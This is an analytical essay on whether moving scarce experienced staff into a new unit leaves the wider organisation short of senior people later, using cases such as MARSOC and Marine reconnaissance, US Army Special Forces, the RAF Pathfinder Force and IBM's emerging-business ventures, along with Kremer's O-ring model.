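# Concentrating Scarce Experts on a New Capability: Does It Leave the Wider Organisation Short of Senior Staff?

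## How organisations produce senior staff, and what a new unit takes from them

An organisation that needs a new capability often sets up a separate unit, such as a special operations force or a cyber command, and staffs it with experienced people from its existing teams. These people are scarce, and they also train the juniors who will replace them. Armed forces, laboratories and companies have all had to ask whether such transfers eventually leave the rest of the organisation short of experienced people. This is hard to establish because any shortage would appear years after the transfers and could also have other causes.

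The US Marine Corps had this problem after it created a special operations command, MARSOC, in 2006 and drew many of its first members from reconnaissance units, the small teams that scout ahead of the main force. Brian Yarolem, then operations chief of 1st Reconnaissance Battalion, was preparing it for Iraq and recalled in Marine Corps Times' *Marine recon rebrands* (2015) that it lost "all of our middle management", from corporals up to staff sergeants. Eight years later, according to Military Times' *MARSOC and recon* (2014), the reconnaissance units were short of gunnery sergeants and master sergeants, the leaders who would normally have risen from those ranks.

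The new unit is the team that builds or runs the new capability, and the home organisation supplies its people. Here, MARSOC was the new unit and the rest of the Marine Corps was the home organisation. Senior staff are people who can work without supervision and train others, in this case the experienced sergeants. Concentration means placing a large share of senior staff in the new unit.

### The two jobs of senior staff

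The visible part of senior staff's job is doing the hardest work. NASA's Psyche mission, a spacecraft of about $1 billion bound for a metal-rich asteroid, missed its 2022 launch after its guidance software arrived about eight months late. An independent review board reported in NASA's *Psyche IRB Recommendations* (2022) that experienced guidance specialists, once added to the project, quickly raised doubts that it could meet either the main launch window or the backup. The board considered the existing team exceptionally hardworking, but the team lacked people who had seen enough missions to recognise the trouble earlier.

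The other job is training successors, and it competes with the first for the same hours. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, measured this among software engineers at a Fortune 500 company. They compared 637 engineers whose whole team sat in one building with 418 whose teams were split between two buildings several blocks apart. Before the pandemic, the engineers in one-building teams received 23 percent more comments on their code, and about three quarters of that gap disappeared when the offices closed. But sitting together cut the number of programs written per month by an estimated 21 percent. Senior engineers accounted for most of the drop, though very junior ones wrote less too, probably because they had more feedback to answer. In a later version with data up to 2024, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025) estimated the gain in feedback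 at 18.3 percent and again found that experienced engineers wrote less code.

This study looked at seating at one company with a young workforce, so its percentages are a poor guide to a Marine battalion. The conflict between doing one's own work and teaching juniors is more general, and it helps explain why managers overlook teaching when they reassign people. Anyone who counts programs per month will see an engineer's teaching as lost output. A staffing list shows the post a person holds but seldom the juniors whose work that person corrects. If the person moves, the organisation can put someone else in the post and the tasks get done again, but the loss of teaching becomes apparent only when a junior comes up for promotion and is not ready.

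The seating study gives some reason to doubt that an expert can go on mentoring their old team from the new unit. A ten-minute walk between teammates reduced feedback about as much as working in different cities did. When a team that had sat together hired one engineer in another building, feedback fell even among those who still shared a room.

### The training pipeline and the internal labour market

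A training pipeline is the sequence of recruitment, supervised work and promotion that turns juniors into senior staff. The formal training alone can take more than a year. Watts's *Attitude and Spirit* describes nearly 40 weeks of continuous training between a Marine's arrival at boot camp and graduation from the Basic Reconnaissance Course. Another six months of parachute, diving and survival training follow before the Marine can join a reconnaissance battalion, still as a beginner after about fifteen months of training.

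The rest happens on the job. Watts describes how Lawrence Livingston, a staff sergeant in Vietnam, taught Robert Buda first to walk at the head of a patrol and later to lead a team. When the Corps sent Livingston home for officer training, he chose Buda to replace him. A manual can set out the procedures for a patrol, but learning to judge when they no longer fit takes practice on real cases, with someone there who can spot mistakes and explain them. Much of this is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which an expert can use but cannot fully put into words. Even in software, where the work is digital and leaves a written record, the comments that engineers lost when they moved apart were mainly the ones that taught them how to test their code.

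Each stage of a pipeline also depends on the one before. The Marine Corps had courses for future reconnaissance team leaders and unit leaders, but attendance fell because units could not spare the students. Jason Quinn, an officer at the training company, told Marine Corps Times that the men were home for only seven months between deployments. He blamed losses to MARSOC, combat casualties, failures in the basic course and ordinary departures. A unit short of mid-level staff keeps its sergeants at work and postpones the training that would make them leaders. It cannot catch up simply by recruiting more beginners, because the supervision ratio (the number of trainees one senior person can train at a time without the training getting worse) limits how many it can take on.

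Many organisations have no quick way round this, because they fill senior posts from within. The labour economists Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore gave the standard account of such internal labour markets in *Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis* (1971). Workers enter at a few junior levels, called ports of entry, and their promotion and pay then depend more on administrative rules and custom than on outside competition. Doeringer and Piore traced the arrangement partly to skills that are learned on the job and useful mainly in one organisation, which means outside candidates may lack them.

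Armed forces have to produce nearly all their senior staff themselves. No employer outside the Marine Corps produces reconnaissance gunnery sergeants. The Corps can pay people to move in from its other specialties. Marine Corps Times' *Recon shortage* (2018) reports that a sergeant who switched to reconnaissance that year could collect $90,000 in bonuses. Such a sergeant brings rank and general experience but still has to learn reconnaissance.

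In such a system, a shortage at one rank moves up the ranks over time. A corporal with three or four years' service in 2006 would have had eleven or twelve by 2014, about when a Marine might be a gunnery sergeant. If the new unit takes the corporals, the home organisation may be short of corporals at first and short of leaders most of a decade later.

### Ways to staff a new unit

Yarolem described a method in which the new unit hand-picks individuals. The unit gets the people it most wants, and several teams each lose the members closest to leading them. Major General Frederick Padilla, the Corps' operations director, said that many reconnaissance Marines "are exactly what MARSOC is looking for". The qualities that attract a recruiter are also likely to be the ones from which juniors learn most.

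The Marine Corps also moved whole teams. In October 2006 it activated the first Marine Special Operations Battalion. MARSOC's *1st MSOB stand up marks evolution of 1st Force Recon* records that the Corps deactivated 1st Force Reconnaissance Company in the same ceremony. SOFREP, a website run by military veterans and a weaker source than the others, reports that about three quarters of the people in the two Force Reconnaissance units went to the new battalions. When a team moves together, it keeps its working habits, its juniors keep their teachers, and the teams that stay behind keep their leaders. But the home organisation loses the function that the team performed. The Corps went without Force Reconnaissance, its most highly trained scouts, for nearly two years.

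Secondment lends people to the new unit and expects them back. Armed forces usually do this by rotation, a posting of fixed length. The home organisation gives up their work and teaching for a known period, but the new unit must keep training replacements. Analysts at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and Marine Corps, calculated that MARSOC, the Marine Corps' special operations command, was spending nearly $184,000 on special operations training for each enlisted Marine, most of whom then moved on to other parts of the Corps. They estimated that a permanent career path would at least double the return on that money. The Corps created one in late 2011, and 374 reconnaissance Marines, mostly staff sergeants and above, transferred at once. Because the new path let MARSOC keep its people, the rest of the Corps lost these Marines permanently.

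Hiring from outside takes nobody from the home organisation, at least at first. It works only where an outside market exists, and newcomers still need experienced colleagues to show them how the organisation works. The new unit may also outbid the home organisation for the same applicants. In 2014, MARSOC and the reconnaissance units both offered bonuses of up to $50,500 to much the same kind of Marine.

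The slowest method is to train juniors for the new unit from the start. US Cyber Command relied heavily on training when it built 133 teams between 2013 and 2018; every intelligence analyst on the teams, for example, had to take the same 14 courses. GAO's *DOD Training* (2019), an audit for Congress, found that the command still relied on the National Security Agency's school for most of the foundation courses outside those for the defensive teams. Training beginners for a new unit lets an organisation keep its practitioners in their jobs, but it takes up instructors' time.

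Most new units mix these methods, as MARSOC did. According to CNA, ordinary infantry Marines made up most of its troops by 2008. Reconnaissance Marines were therefore a minority in MARSOC, but their departure still depleted the units they left. The effect on the home organisation depends on the share of its own senior staff that leaves, which can be large even when they make up a small part of the new unit.

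### Three harms

Complaints about concentrating experts often conflate three harms that differ in timing and remedy. The first is an immediate drop in output. Many officials told GAO auditors that the armed services had moved people among the cyber teams, and that the teams they left became less ready for their missions. Cyber Command's leaders had put getting every team declared fully operational ahead of keeping the teams ready. Slow security clearances and a high pace of operations also hurt readiness, which was already improving when GAO reported. This kind of loss shows quickly, and managers can often repair it soon after.

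A current decline in training is harder to see. The Psyche review board's findings, as NASA (2022) presented them, included inexperienced managers in several positions, too many people in assignments beyond their experience and a lack of mentoring. The board told the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, to put experienced people back into its line organisation, the standing engineering departments that assign staff to projects and check their work. It also called it critically important for early-career employees to work beside seasoned ones. The laboratory had spread its experts over too many projects rather than concentrating them in one new unit, but juniors go untaught in both cases. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the board traced the problems to staffing limits across the whole laboratory. NASA postponed another mission, VERITAS, by about three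 years, partly to bring the workload back into line with the workforce.

The third harm, and the one at issue here, is a later shortage of senior people. Departures can cause it directly, because the people who leave would have filled the senior posts. The juniors they would have taught may also develop more slowly or never reach the standard. The direct loss of senior people certainly contributed to the Marine shortage of 2014, since hundreds of senior Marines had transferred less than three years before. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much lost teaching contributed.

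One harm is also not a reliable sign of another. Output can dip and recover within months as deputies take over, with no lasting effect on the supply of leaders. Output can also rise while training gets worse, if senior people spend time on their own work that they used to spend correcting juniors. A home organisation that tracks only output could mistake this for an improvement.

### A question that evidence can answer

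The testable question is whether an organisation that gives a large share of its senior staff to a new unit has fewer qualified people for its own senior posts, about one training pipeline later, than it would have had if it had staffed the unit differently. The comparison is with another way of staffing the unit because an organisation that needs the capability cannot choose to do nothing. In practice, researchers have to compare the organisation with similar teams that lost few or no people. Without such teams, the Marine case proves little, because combat deaths, course failures and repeated deployments would have thinned the reconnaissance units anyway.

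The effect on senior staff has to be measured over a period long enough for a recruit to become senior, because a shorter period can reverse the apparent effect. Emanuel and colleagues found that engineers who sat near all their teammates were less likely to be promoted early but more likely to be promoted eventually, and pay followed the same pattern. After one year, good training would have looked harmful to their careers. The Marine figures also changed over time. By 2018 the reconnaissance field had more corporals than juniors below them, for reasons officials said they did not know, and concern had shifted to the lowest ranks.

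A shortage of senior staff is better measured by the number of people qualified for each senior post than by total headcount or ratios of staff to posts. This measure separately counts those the home organisation has trained since the transfer and those who have come back from the new unit. Total headcount can hide an imbalance between grades. Marine reconnaissance units had 928 of the 1,146 Marines they needed in 2015, or 81 percent, and enough for almost 90 percent of their posts in 2018, when the Corps ranked the field's balance of junior grades as the most distorted of any. Ratios can also mislead, because they can improve when posts are cut. In 2014 officials expected a planned cut of about 230 reconnaissance posts to ease the shortage of senior enlisted men within four to six years, which would not require training any more leaders.

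## The view that concentration weakens the rest of the organisation

The best-known statement of this view is a short passage on special forces in *Defeat into Victory* (1956), the war memoir of Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded the British Fourteenth Army in Burma from 1943 to 1945 and led it to victory over the Japanese. The French historian Éric Denécé, who reprints the passage in translation in *Réflexions sur les forces spéciales*, counts more than thirty special units that Britain formed during the war. Slim had used most kinds of these units in Burma and admired their courage, but concluded that they were a waste of men, equipment and time. American officers have since applied his argument to the growth of their own special operations forces after 2001.

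### Slim's argument

According to Slim, special units attracted the best soldiers from ordinary units with better conditions, promises of excitement and a good deal of propaganda. Occasionally the army converted a whole ordinary unit without asking for volunteers, then sent the men who fell below the standard or were over an age limit to less favoured corps. Both methods concentrated the stronger soldiers in special units and left the weaker ones to the rest of the army.

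He thought this lowered the quality of the ordinary infantry in two ways. The first was by "skimming the cream off it", a phrase that *America's Special Operations Problem* (R.D. Hooker, 2023) quotes from the book. Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, had made much the same objection to the Pathfinder Force, an elite unit that marked targets for other bombers. The second was that if the army kept a special corps for difficult raids or river crossings, ordinary infantry would start to think these were beyond them. Slim believed that any well-trained battalion should be able to do what a commando could, and said that his own battalions had done it. He compared the fashion for special forces to founding a royal corps of tree climbers and then excusing every other soldier from climbing trees.

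The damage mattered to Slim because he thought victory depended on the average quality of an army's standard units. "Armies do not win wars by means of a few bodies of super-soldiers," he wrote. Special units also spent far less time in action than ordinary divisions, because they had to withdraw and recover after each operation. Thompson (1999), in *‘Private armies’ without ‘proper soldiers’?*, suggests that Slim probably had the Chindits in mind, a force that marched into Burma behind Japanese lines. About 1,000 of the roughly 3,200 men on the first Chindit expedition went missing, and very few of those who came back were fit for active service again. An army that lends good soldiers to such a unit cannot count on getting them back to train others.

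The argument has five premises:

1. Special units take a disproportionate share of the best soldiers from ordinary units.
2. The soldiers who remain are therefore worse on average.
3. Ordinary soldiers come to think of hard tasks as someone else's job.
4. Armies win wars mainly through the average quality of their ordinary units.
5. Special units do too little fighting to repay what they absorb.

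Nearly all of Slim's argument concerns the army's quality at the time. Taking good soldiers out lowers the average at once, and the comparison of resources used with results is about the war then being fought. The belief that hard tasks belong to others could also reduce the number of capable leaders later, because a battalion that never attempts a difficult raid will produce no sergeants who have led one. But Slim's argument points to a future shortage mainly if we also assume that the soldiers who left would have become or trained the next generation of leaders, and that nobody else can replace them in time. Someone could accept everything Slim wrote about fighting quality and still doubt that assumption.

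Slim also made an exception for small parties that worked behind enemy lines, on tasks such as sabotage, intelligence and leading resistance movements. He wanted to keep these because they needed few people and skills that no army could expect of an ordinary soldier. Denécé points out that these are the units armies have called special forces since the Cold War. Slim was criticising larger formations that did what he considered normal infantry work, so whether his criticism applies to a modern force depends partly on what the force does. Hooker, a retired US Army colonel, argues that American special operations forces moved towards the kind Slim opposed. During the war on terror, for example, Army Special Forces largely neglected their original job of training and leading foreign fighters and carried out raids instead.

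### How American special operations forces grew

US Special Operations Command is the headquarters for the special units of all the armed services. In *Special Operations Forces and the Army's Future*, written after a hostage rescue in January 2012, retired Army officer Kevin Benson put its strength at 60,000 people, double its size in September 2001. By 2020 it had 66,000, according to *Searching from Within* (Mourouzis, 2020), an Army lieutenant colonel's study of Special Forces recruiting. Only about 8,200 of them were enlisted operators, the people who carry out the missions. About 5,000 of these belonged to Army Special Forces, known as the Green Berets, whose basic unit is a team of 12.

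The Green Berets grew fastest some years after the war on terror began. In a February 2006 review, the Pentagon called for a third more Special Forces battalions. Armed Forces Journal's *The spec ops stretch* (2006) reported a consensus among Special Forces soldiers that the five new active-duty battalions would need about 1,000 extra Green Berets. The Army then added a battalion a year from 2008 to 2012, according to Shwedo's *Expansibility and Army Special Operations Forces* (2017).

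Active and retired Special Forces officers had told Armed Forces Journal that expansion would fail unless the regular Army grew too, because that was where their recruits came from. Instead, the regular Army shrank for much of the following decade. Between 2011 and 2017, the enlisted ranks from which Special Forces recruit lost nearly 90,000 soldiers, by Mourouzis's figures. The same problem arises in Britain, where special forces recruit disproportionately from units that are already selective, such as the Royal Marines, according to TheArticle's *Are Special Forces still special?* A new unit that stays the same size while the home organisation shrinks takes a larger share of the people who remain.

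### Whom the recruiters take

A battalion of Army recruiters seeks only serving soldiers for the Green Berets and the Army's other special operations units. Soldiers from any Army unit can apply to the Green Berets if they meet limits on age and rank, pass a medical examination and are willing to learn parachuting. They then attend a 24-day selection course, which about a third of candidates have historically passed. Those who pass move to Fort Bragg in North Carolina for training that can last more than two years.

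Nearly all Green Beret recruits hold ranks from private first class to staff sergeant. The average enlisted recruit in 2019 was 26 years old, had served five years, and scored well above the minimum on the Army's aptitude test. Sergeants first class, one rank above staff sergeant, made up less than 3 percent of recruits. The Green Berets therefore take few senior soldiers. Most recruits have finished the early stages of training and either lead a small team or soon could. As with the Marine corporals who left for MARSOC, any resulting shortage of senior soldiers would appear only years later.

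An obvious reply to Slim is that special forces are a small part of an army. Arithmetic supports this reply where the average is concerned. If a share *s* of an army leaves, and the leavers are better than the army's average by an amount *d*, the average of those who stay falls by *d* × *s*/(1 − *s*). The Green Berets made up about 1.5 percent of the Army in 2020, so their absence would lower the average of the rest by about 1.5 percent of *d*, which is probably too little to notice. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Jan Kallberg used a broader count and found one special forces member for every 14 soldiers in the Army, a ratio he calls crude. Even that share would lower the average by only 7 or 8 percent of *d*.

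The reply is weaker for future leaders, because recruiters do not draw evenly on the Army. Less than 0.5 percent of the enlisted force becomes Green Beret recruits each year. But the entry requirements rule out nearly three quarters of the soldiers at the right ranks, so recruiters could take 2 percent or more of those who qualify each year. Andrew Feickert, a special operations analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told Armed Forces Journal that the Rangers, the Army's elite raiding infantry, would find their extra sergeants and officers mainly in light infantry and airborne units. A few battalions could therefore suffer a serious loss even if the army-wide percentage were small.

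### Recruiting civilians instead

In 2002 the Army also began recruiting civilians directly into Special Forces training, through the 18X programme, so that it could take fewer serving soldiers. A recently retired special operations general told Armed Forces Journal that the programme was an admission that the Army could no longer fill Special Forces from its own bases. In fiscal 2005, 375 of the 791 active-duty enlisted graduates of the Special Forces qualification course came from 18X, and in fiscal 2006 about 280 out of 750 did.

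Direct recruitment through 18X limited how many soldiers Special Forces took from ordinary units, but the number still rose. In 2001, before 18X existed, the course graduated 282 enlisted soldiers. In 2005 it graduated 416 who had not come through 18X, nearly 50% more, and 375 who had. Without 18X, the Army would have had to find those 375 in its own ranks or accept a smaller expansion. The Army cut its 18X recruiting targets for 2006 and 2007, and in 2020 Mourouzis described Special Forces as filling their ranks almost exclusively with serving soldiers.

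Recruiting civilians also moves some of the teaching into the new unit. Some of the officers Armed Forces Journal interviewed thought the recruits were fit and energetic but lacked tactical experience. Experienced Special Forces sergeants were meanwhile leaving for private security firms. One officer had come to support the programme after initial scepticism, but still mentioned "catastrophic failures" caused by inexperience. The qualification course also needed instructors, and experienced Special Forces sergeants could come only from the teams in the field, which a lieutenant colonel called a "Catch-22". The command's spokesman replied that it could meet its targets without a significant increase in instructors beyond those already planned. If the officers were right, the expansion was weakening training inside Special Forces as well as in the units they recruited from.

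Another reply to Slim is that some people join the Army, or stay in it, only because special units exist. The 18X programme gives this some support. By 2006 about 1,000 of its recruits were entering the qualification course each year, and at least some of them would presumably not have enlisted for an ordinary infantry battalion. When a soldier transfers to a special unit instead of leaving the Army, his old battalion is no worse off, because it would have lost him anyway.

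It is harder to tell how many soldiers fit that description. Mourouzis used an April 2017 survey of nearly 16,000 enlisted soldiers and identified 275 who went on to attend Special Forces selection by February 2020. Of these, 83 percent had said in 2017 that they were looking for or considering a different Army job, against 54 percent of those who never attended. Soldiers who want a different Army job are not necessarily ready to leave the Army, so the survey only partly supports the reply. One of the motives soldiers rated highest was serving with others who want to be there and want to perform. If committed soldiers leave to find committed colleagues, each departure makes their old unit a little less attractive to the committed soldiers who remain.

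### What ordinary units reported

Hooker gives the most specific account of the damage. In early January 2020 the 82nd Airborne Division, which the Army is supposed to keep at the highest readiness of any division, sent troops to Kuwait with no notice. One of its rifle platoons deployed without any of the staff sergeants who should have led its squads. In the same unit, one platoon lost four platoon leaders within a calendar year as junior officers left for special operations. Hooker's source is an interview with a company-grade officer (a captain or lieutenant) who took part in the deployment. In a note, he adds that the interviewee lost 16 sergeants to Special Forces in one year as a battalion commander. Company-grade officers do not normally command battalions, so the two accounts may come from different people.

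Other commanders have tried to keep their soldiers from leaving for Special Forces. Mourouzis writes that units often regard Special Forces recruiting as "personnel poaching" and that some quietly discourage applicants. Many Green Berets say their old units punished them for volunteering, and the Army has had to issue orders against such interference. Within special operations, the Rangers also object when Special Forces recruiters visit them, according to the retired general. These reactions show that commanders value the people they are losing, but a commander has reason to resist losing a good sergeant even if the Army as a whole would gain from the move.

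Benson's complaint is closer to Slim's point about belief. In January 2012 American special operators parachuted into Somalia, rescued two hostages and left by helicopter. Benson asked why the military had not sent a company of paratroopers from the 82nd Airborne or of Marines from a nearby ship, and whether it no longer trusted its regular infantry with such missions. He accepted that the raid that killed Osama bin Laden was a job for special forces. One raid does not show that regular infantry had become less capable, but if commanders always choose specialists, the infantry gets no chance to practise such missions.

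This evidence is all testimony, and neither Hooker nor Benson compares battalions that lost many sergeants to special operations with similar battalions that lost few. Nor does either track how many of the soldiers who stayed later qualified to lead squads and platoons. Other causes are also plausible, since the enlisted force had shrunk by 2020 and new advisory units, the Security Force Assistance Brigades, were recruiting from the same soldiers. Green Beret recruitment is a less likely explanation for a shortage that year because the number of enlisted soldiers volunteering for the Green Berets had been falling for a decade, although the Rangers and other units were also recruiting.

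If the expansion did leave the ordinary infantry short of leaders, Hooker's article suggests that the shortage should be worse among its platoon and company sergeants than among its officers. He complains that former Rangers increasingly monopolise the command of Army infantry battalions. This may be unfair to the officers left out, but it also means that many of the officers who went to the Rangers came back to senior posts in the regular Army. He says that officers come and go in special operations units, while senior enlisted leaders stay much longer, and that the units put very senior sergeants in charge of very small teams.

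## The view that a new capability needs the best people together

Slim complained that special units took good soldiers for work that ordinary battalions could do. Supporters of concentration are thinking of a different kind of work, where one weak performer can ruin everyone else's. If an organisation spreads its best people evenly across teams doing such work, every team has a weak member and none does the job well. They also argue that established units handle new work badly, and that the people left behind will learn to fill the vacant posts.

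### The O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave the first of these arguments a mathematical form. The O-rings were seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because these ones malfunctioned. In the model, making a product takes *n* tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A worker with a *q* of 0.9 might do the task perfectly nine times in ten and ruin the product the tenth time. If mistakes are independent, and leaving capital aside, expected output is

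*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *n* × *B*

where *B* is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Because the qualities multiply, a firm cannot make up for one poor worker by adding another.

Suppose four workers with qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 must work in pairs. If a perfect product counts as 1, each pair's output is its two qualities multiplied together. Pairing the strong workers with each other and the weak workers with each other produces 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. For any two qualities *a* and *b*, matching like with like produces (*a* − *b*)² more, here 0.16, because a strong partner adds more to a strong worker's output. Replacing a 0.5 partner with a 0.9 partner adds 0.36 to the output of a 0.9 worker's pair, but only 0.20 to that of a 0.5 worker's pair. In Kremer's competitive market, firms that already have strong staff therefore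 bid the most for strong recruits.

Small differences in quality matter more as the number of tasks grows. Ten workers of quality 0.9 preserve about 35 percent of the product's value, and ten of quality 0.95 preserve about 60 percent. Kremer shows that the best workers should therefore use the most complex technologies. A new capability with many parts that can each go wrong would have a strong claim on the best workers.

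The home organisation still loses in this example. If the strong pair becomes the new unit, the remaining pair produces 0.25, compared with 0.45 for a mixed pair. Total output rises only because the new unit gains more than the home organisation loses. Adding the two outputs together assumes that the two products are about equally valuable. If the home organisation's product were worth more than 1.8 times as much as the new unit's, mixed pairs would be better.

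The result also depends on the kind of work. Kremer mentions critical tasks, such as flying an aircraft, where a second person serves as a backup. If only one partner needs to succeed, the same four workers score 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 in matched pairs and 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 in mixed pairs. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent one. The case for concentration is therefore strongest when the new unit's work has weak links and the home organisation's work is foolproof. The second condition probably doesn't hold for an infantry platoon that deploys without its squad leaders.

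The model leaves out learning on the job. Kremer first treats quality as fixed, then lets people raise it through education before firms hire them, but in neither case does anyone improve by working beside a better colleague. He does suggest that doctors, lawyers and academics may group by ability partly because strong workers are better at teaching and learning from each other, which would add to the case for concentration. But weak workers may learn from strong ones too. Suppose a year beside a 0.9 colleague raises a 0.5 worker to 0.7, and workers in matched pairs do not improve. An organisation that mixes its pairs in the first year and matches them in the second produces 0.90 in the first year and 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 in the second, a total of 2.20. Matching them from the start produces 2.12. Over two years, mixing first produces more if it raises the weaker workers above about 0.64, and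 over a longer period a smaller improvement is enough.

### Separate units for new work

The second argument is about the organisation around the experts. *Meeting the Challenge of Corporate Entrepreneurship* observes that new businesses seldom fit a company's established systems and culture, and that most fail. A department that sells an existing product judges its people by this year's sales, so a project with no customers yet tends to lose whenever it competes for money and staff time.

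In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries, and sorted each project by its place in its company's structure.

| Design | Position of the project | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Inside the existing departments and management | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the organisation but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
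| Unsupported team | Outside the organisation and its management hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | In a separate unit under the company's senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

Eight projects began under one of the first three designs and moved to the ambidextrous one, and seven of them then did substantially better. Three moved the other way, and two of those did substantially worse. The existing business nearly always held steady or improved under the ambidextrous design, while it often declined under the others. The one exception was that functional designs did just as well when the innovation was a direct substitute for an existing product.

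These results are striking, but the sample is small and the companies chose their own designs. A company that can run a separate unit well may simply have better managers. A project could also count as a success if the company had applied some practical learning, which is easier to achieve than a profitable product. A quarter of seven projects is not a whole number, so the percentages may count a project twice if it changed design. O'Reilly and Tushman measured the existing business's competitive performance, not its supply of senior staff.

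Their fullest example also gives only partial support to moving the best people. In 1995 USA Today set up a separate online service with its own floor and staff from outside the paper. The service made a small profit but grew slowly. The newspaper's executives had little reason to help it, and it began to lose talented people. Its head wanted to split it off completely, but in 2000 the publisher, Tom Curley, replaced her with an internal executive who favoured sharing news between print, web and television. The units stayed separate, but their heads met daily, and the company trained print reporters to file for the other media. The online service could then use experienced reporters who still worked for the newspaper.

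### IBM's experienced executives

IBM came closer to concentrating senior people. Snyder (2010), writing for Stanford's business school, recounts how IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, learned in 1999 that one of his units had dropped a promising project under financial pressure. An internal study found 29 technologies and businesses that IBM had developed but not profited from. For example, IBM made the first commercial router, but Cisco dominated that market. According to the study, these failures came from some of the habits that made IBM good at its mature businesses, including its attention to short-term results and existing customers.

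In 2000 IBM began its Emerging Business Opportunities programme, which put experienced managers in charge of new ventures. IBM had previously preferred younger leaders because it expected them to be less attached to its way of doing things, but they often failed. O'Reilly told Snyder that a venture's leader needed enough connections and credibility to get help from the rest of the company, which a newcomer lacked. This reason differs from Kremer's. A leader's connections help a venture only while the rest of the company still has capable people to lend.

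The programme added $15.2 billion to IBM's revenue between 2000 and 2005. Snyder reports that this was a 19 percent increase, against 9 percent from acquisitions, citing *Organizational Ambidexterity* by O'Reilly, Harreld and Tushman. According to the preface to *Corporate Explorer*, written by a former IBM consultant to these ventures, one of them, Life Sciences under Carol Kovac, became a multibillion-dollar business in five years. Both accounts come from people close to the programme, as Harreld worked for IBM. IBM changed the ventures' leaders and its way of managing the ventures at the same time, so the revenue figure cannot show how much the experienced leaders contributed. IBM also made running a venture a step towards its top jobs, so executives who left established divisions could return to senior posts elsewhere in the company.

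### The proposal for a Pathfinder Force

The RAF argued for months in 1942 over whether to concentrate its best bomber crews in one force, and the letters between the two sides cover most of the arguments on the question. D.M. Butt, a civil servant, had examined photographs from British night raids in June and July 1941 and concluded that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Each crew found its own way in the dark, and some were much better at it than others. By early 1941 many airmen thought that a special force should find the target for everyone else. But the RAF distrusted elite squadrons, and its planners waited for Gee, a radio navigation aid that came into service in March 1942.

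That month Group Captain Sydney Bufton, a former squadron commander now at the Air Ministry, proposed a plan to Harris, who had taken over Bomber Command in February. Harris would station six squadrons close together and give them sole responsibility for finding targets. Forty of the Command's best crews would make up a third of the force, and ordinary crews from the six squadrons would make up the rest. Each of the other squadrons would give up about one crew. Bufton thought they would have to do this only once, because the training units could supply later replacements.

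Part of Bufton's reasoning resembles the O-ring model. The first aircraft had to start an unmistakable fire for the rest to aim at, and he believed that this could never happen while "second class crews are mixed with first class ones" in the opening phase. A fire in the wrong place would mislead good crews as well as bad. But he thought that having the crews together mattered even more. Nobody yet knew the right tactics, and he thought that crews who shared a task and a base would work them out. He was confident that the six squadrons would eventually succeed even with their existing crews, and he wanted the forty picked crews mainly to get results sooner.

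### Harris's objection

Harris replied in April that a *corps d'élite* would demoralise the other squadrons and make them less efficient. He also called it unnecessary, because existing methods were "reasonably satisfactory". Bufton used photographs from eight attacks on Essen that spring to calculate that some 90 percent of aircraft had dropped their bombs between five and a hundred miles from the target. Bomber Command checked his figures and found the same error in 109 of 131 photographs, or 83 percent. Harris was less satisfied than he claimed, and in May he told his group commanders, who each ran several squadrons, that nearly all the effort of a raid on Mannheim had gone into bombing fires in the local forests.

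By June he accepted that picked crews should lead each raid, but he wanted them to stay in their own squadrons. These "raid leaders" would wear a special badge and meet once or twice a month to compare methods. The dispute had narrowed to whether the best crews needed to live and work together. Bufton thought they did, because scattered crews could not train together or build on each other's discoveries.

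Harris's most specific objection was that only thirteen squadrons could realistically supply the six for the new force. Some aircraft were unsuitable, and Allied governments restricted the posting of their own airmen. He said the effect on the other seven of the thirteen would be "disastrous". Bufton had assumed that each squadron in the Command would give up one crew. If Harris was right, the loss would fall much more heavily on a few squadrons.

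Promotion was another difficulty, because many of the officers in a target-finding squadron would probably have become squadron commanders if they had stayed spread across the Command. Bufton replied that the crews held temporary ranks and did not know from one day to the next whether they would survive, so promotion mattered little to them. His reply did not address who would command the other squadrons.

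### The compromise of August 1942

Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, settled the matter by writing to Harris on 14 June that the problem was too great for anything less than the best. He was reluctant to impose the scheme, but Harris gave way. RAF Pathfinders' *PFF – Formation* dates the force to 15 August 1942 and quotes Harris's memoir: "I was over-ruled by the Air Ministry."

The Air Ministry got a separate force whose crews worked together. Harris chose its name and kept it under his own headquarters, without the status of a full group. He also fought the Treasury for a one-rank promotion for members who proved themselves. In return, they had to fly sixty operations without a break, at greater risk than other crews because they reached the target first. The commander, Donald Bennett, was an outstanding navigator but junior in rank to the group commanders whose crews he needed.

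Those commanders were reluctant to part with their best people. In September 1943 Bennett complained to Harris that he was "not getting the very best of the crews". Bufton said after the war that the force had at times carried a "deadweight" of crews straight from training units. The Pathfinders are therefore a better test of grouping good crews than of gathering all the best ones.

### What happened to accuracy

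The force first flew on 18 August 1942, about six days after German jamming made Gee ineffective. It had no equipment that other squadrons lacked. Over the following seven months, bombing became more concentrated but hardly more accurate. The share of photographs within three miles of the centre of the bombing rose from 35 to 50 percent, while the share within three miles of the intended aiming point rose only from 32 to 37 percent. Winter weather may have hidden part of the improvement.

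But the bombs now tended to miss together. Before August, crews had scattered their bombs widely, but their errors largely cancelled out, and the centre of the bombing was clearly off target in only about 14 percent of attacks. Afterwards, when the Pathfinders marked the wrong place, everyone bombed it, and the figure rose to about 67 percent. In Kremer's model, workers make mistakes independently. Once one force marked the target for everyone, its mistakes affected the whole raid, so its quality mattered more than before.

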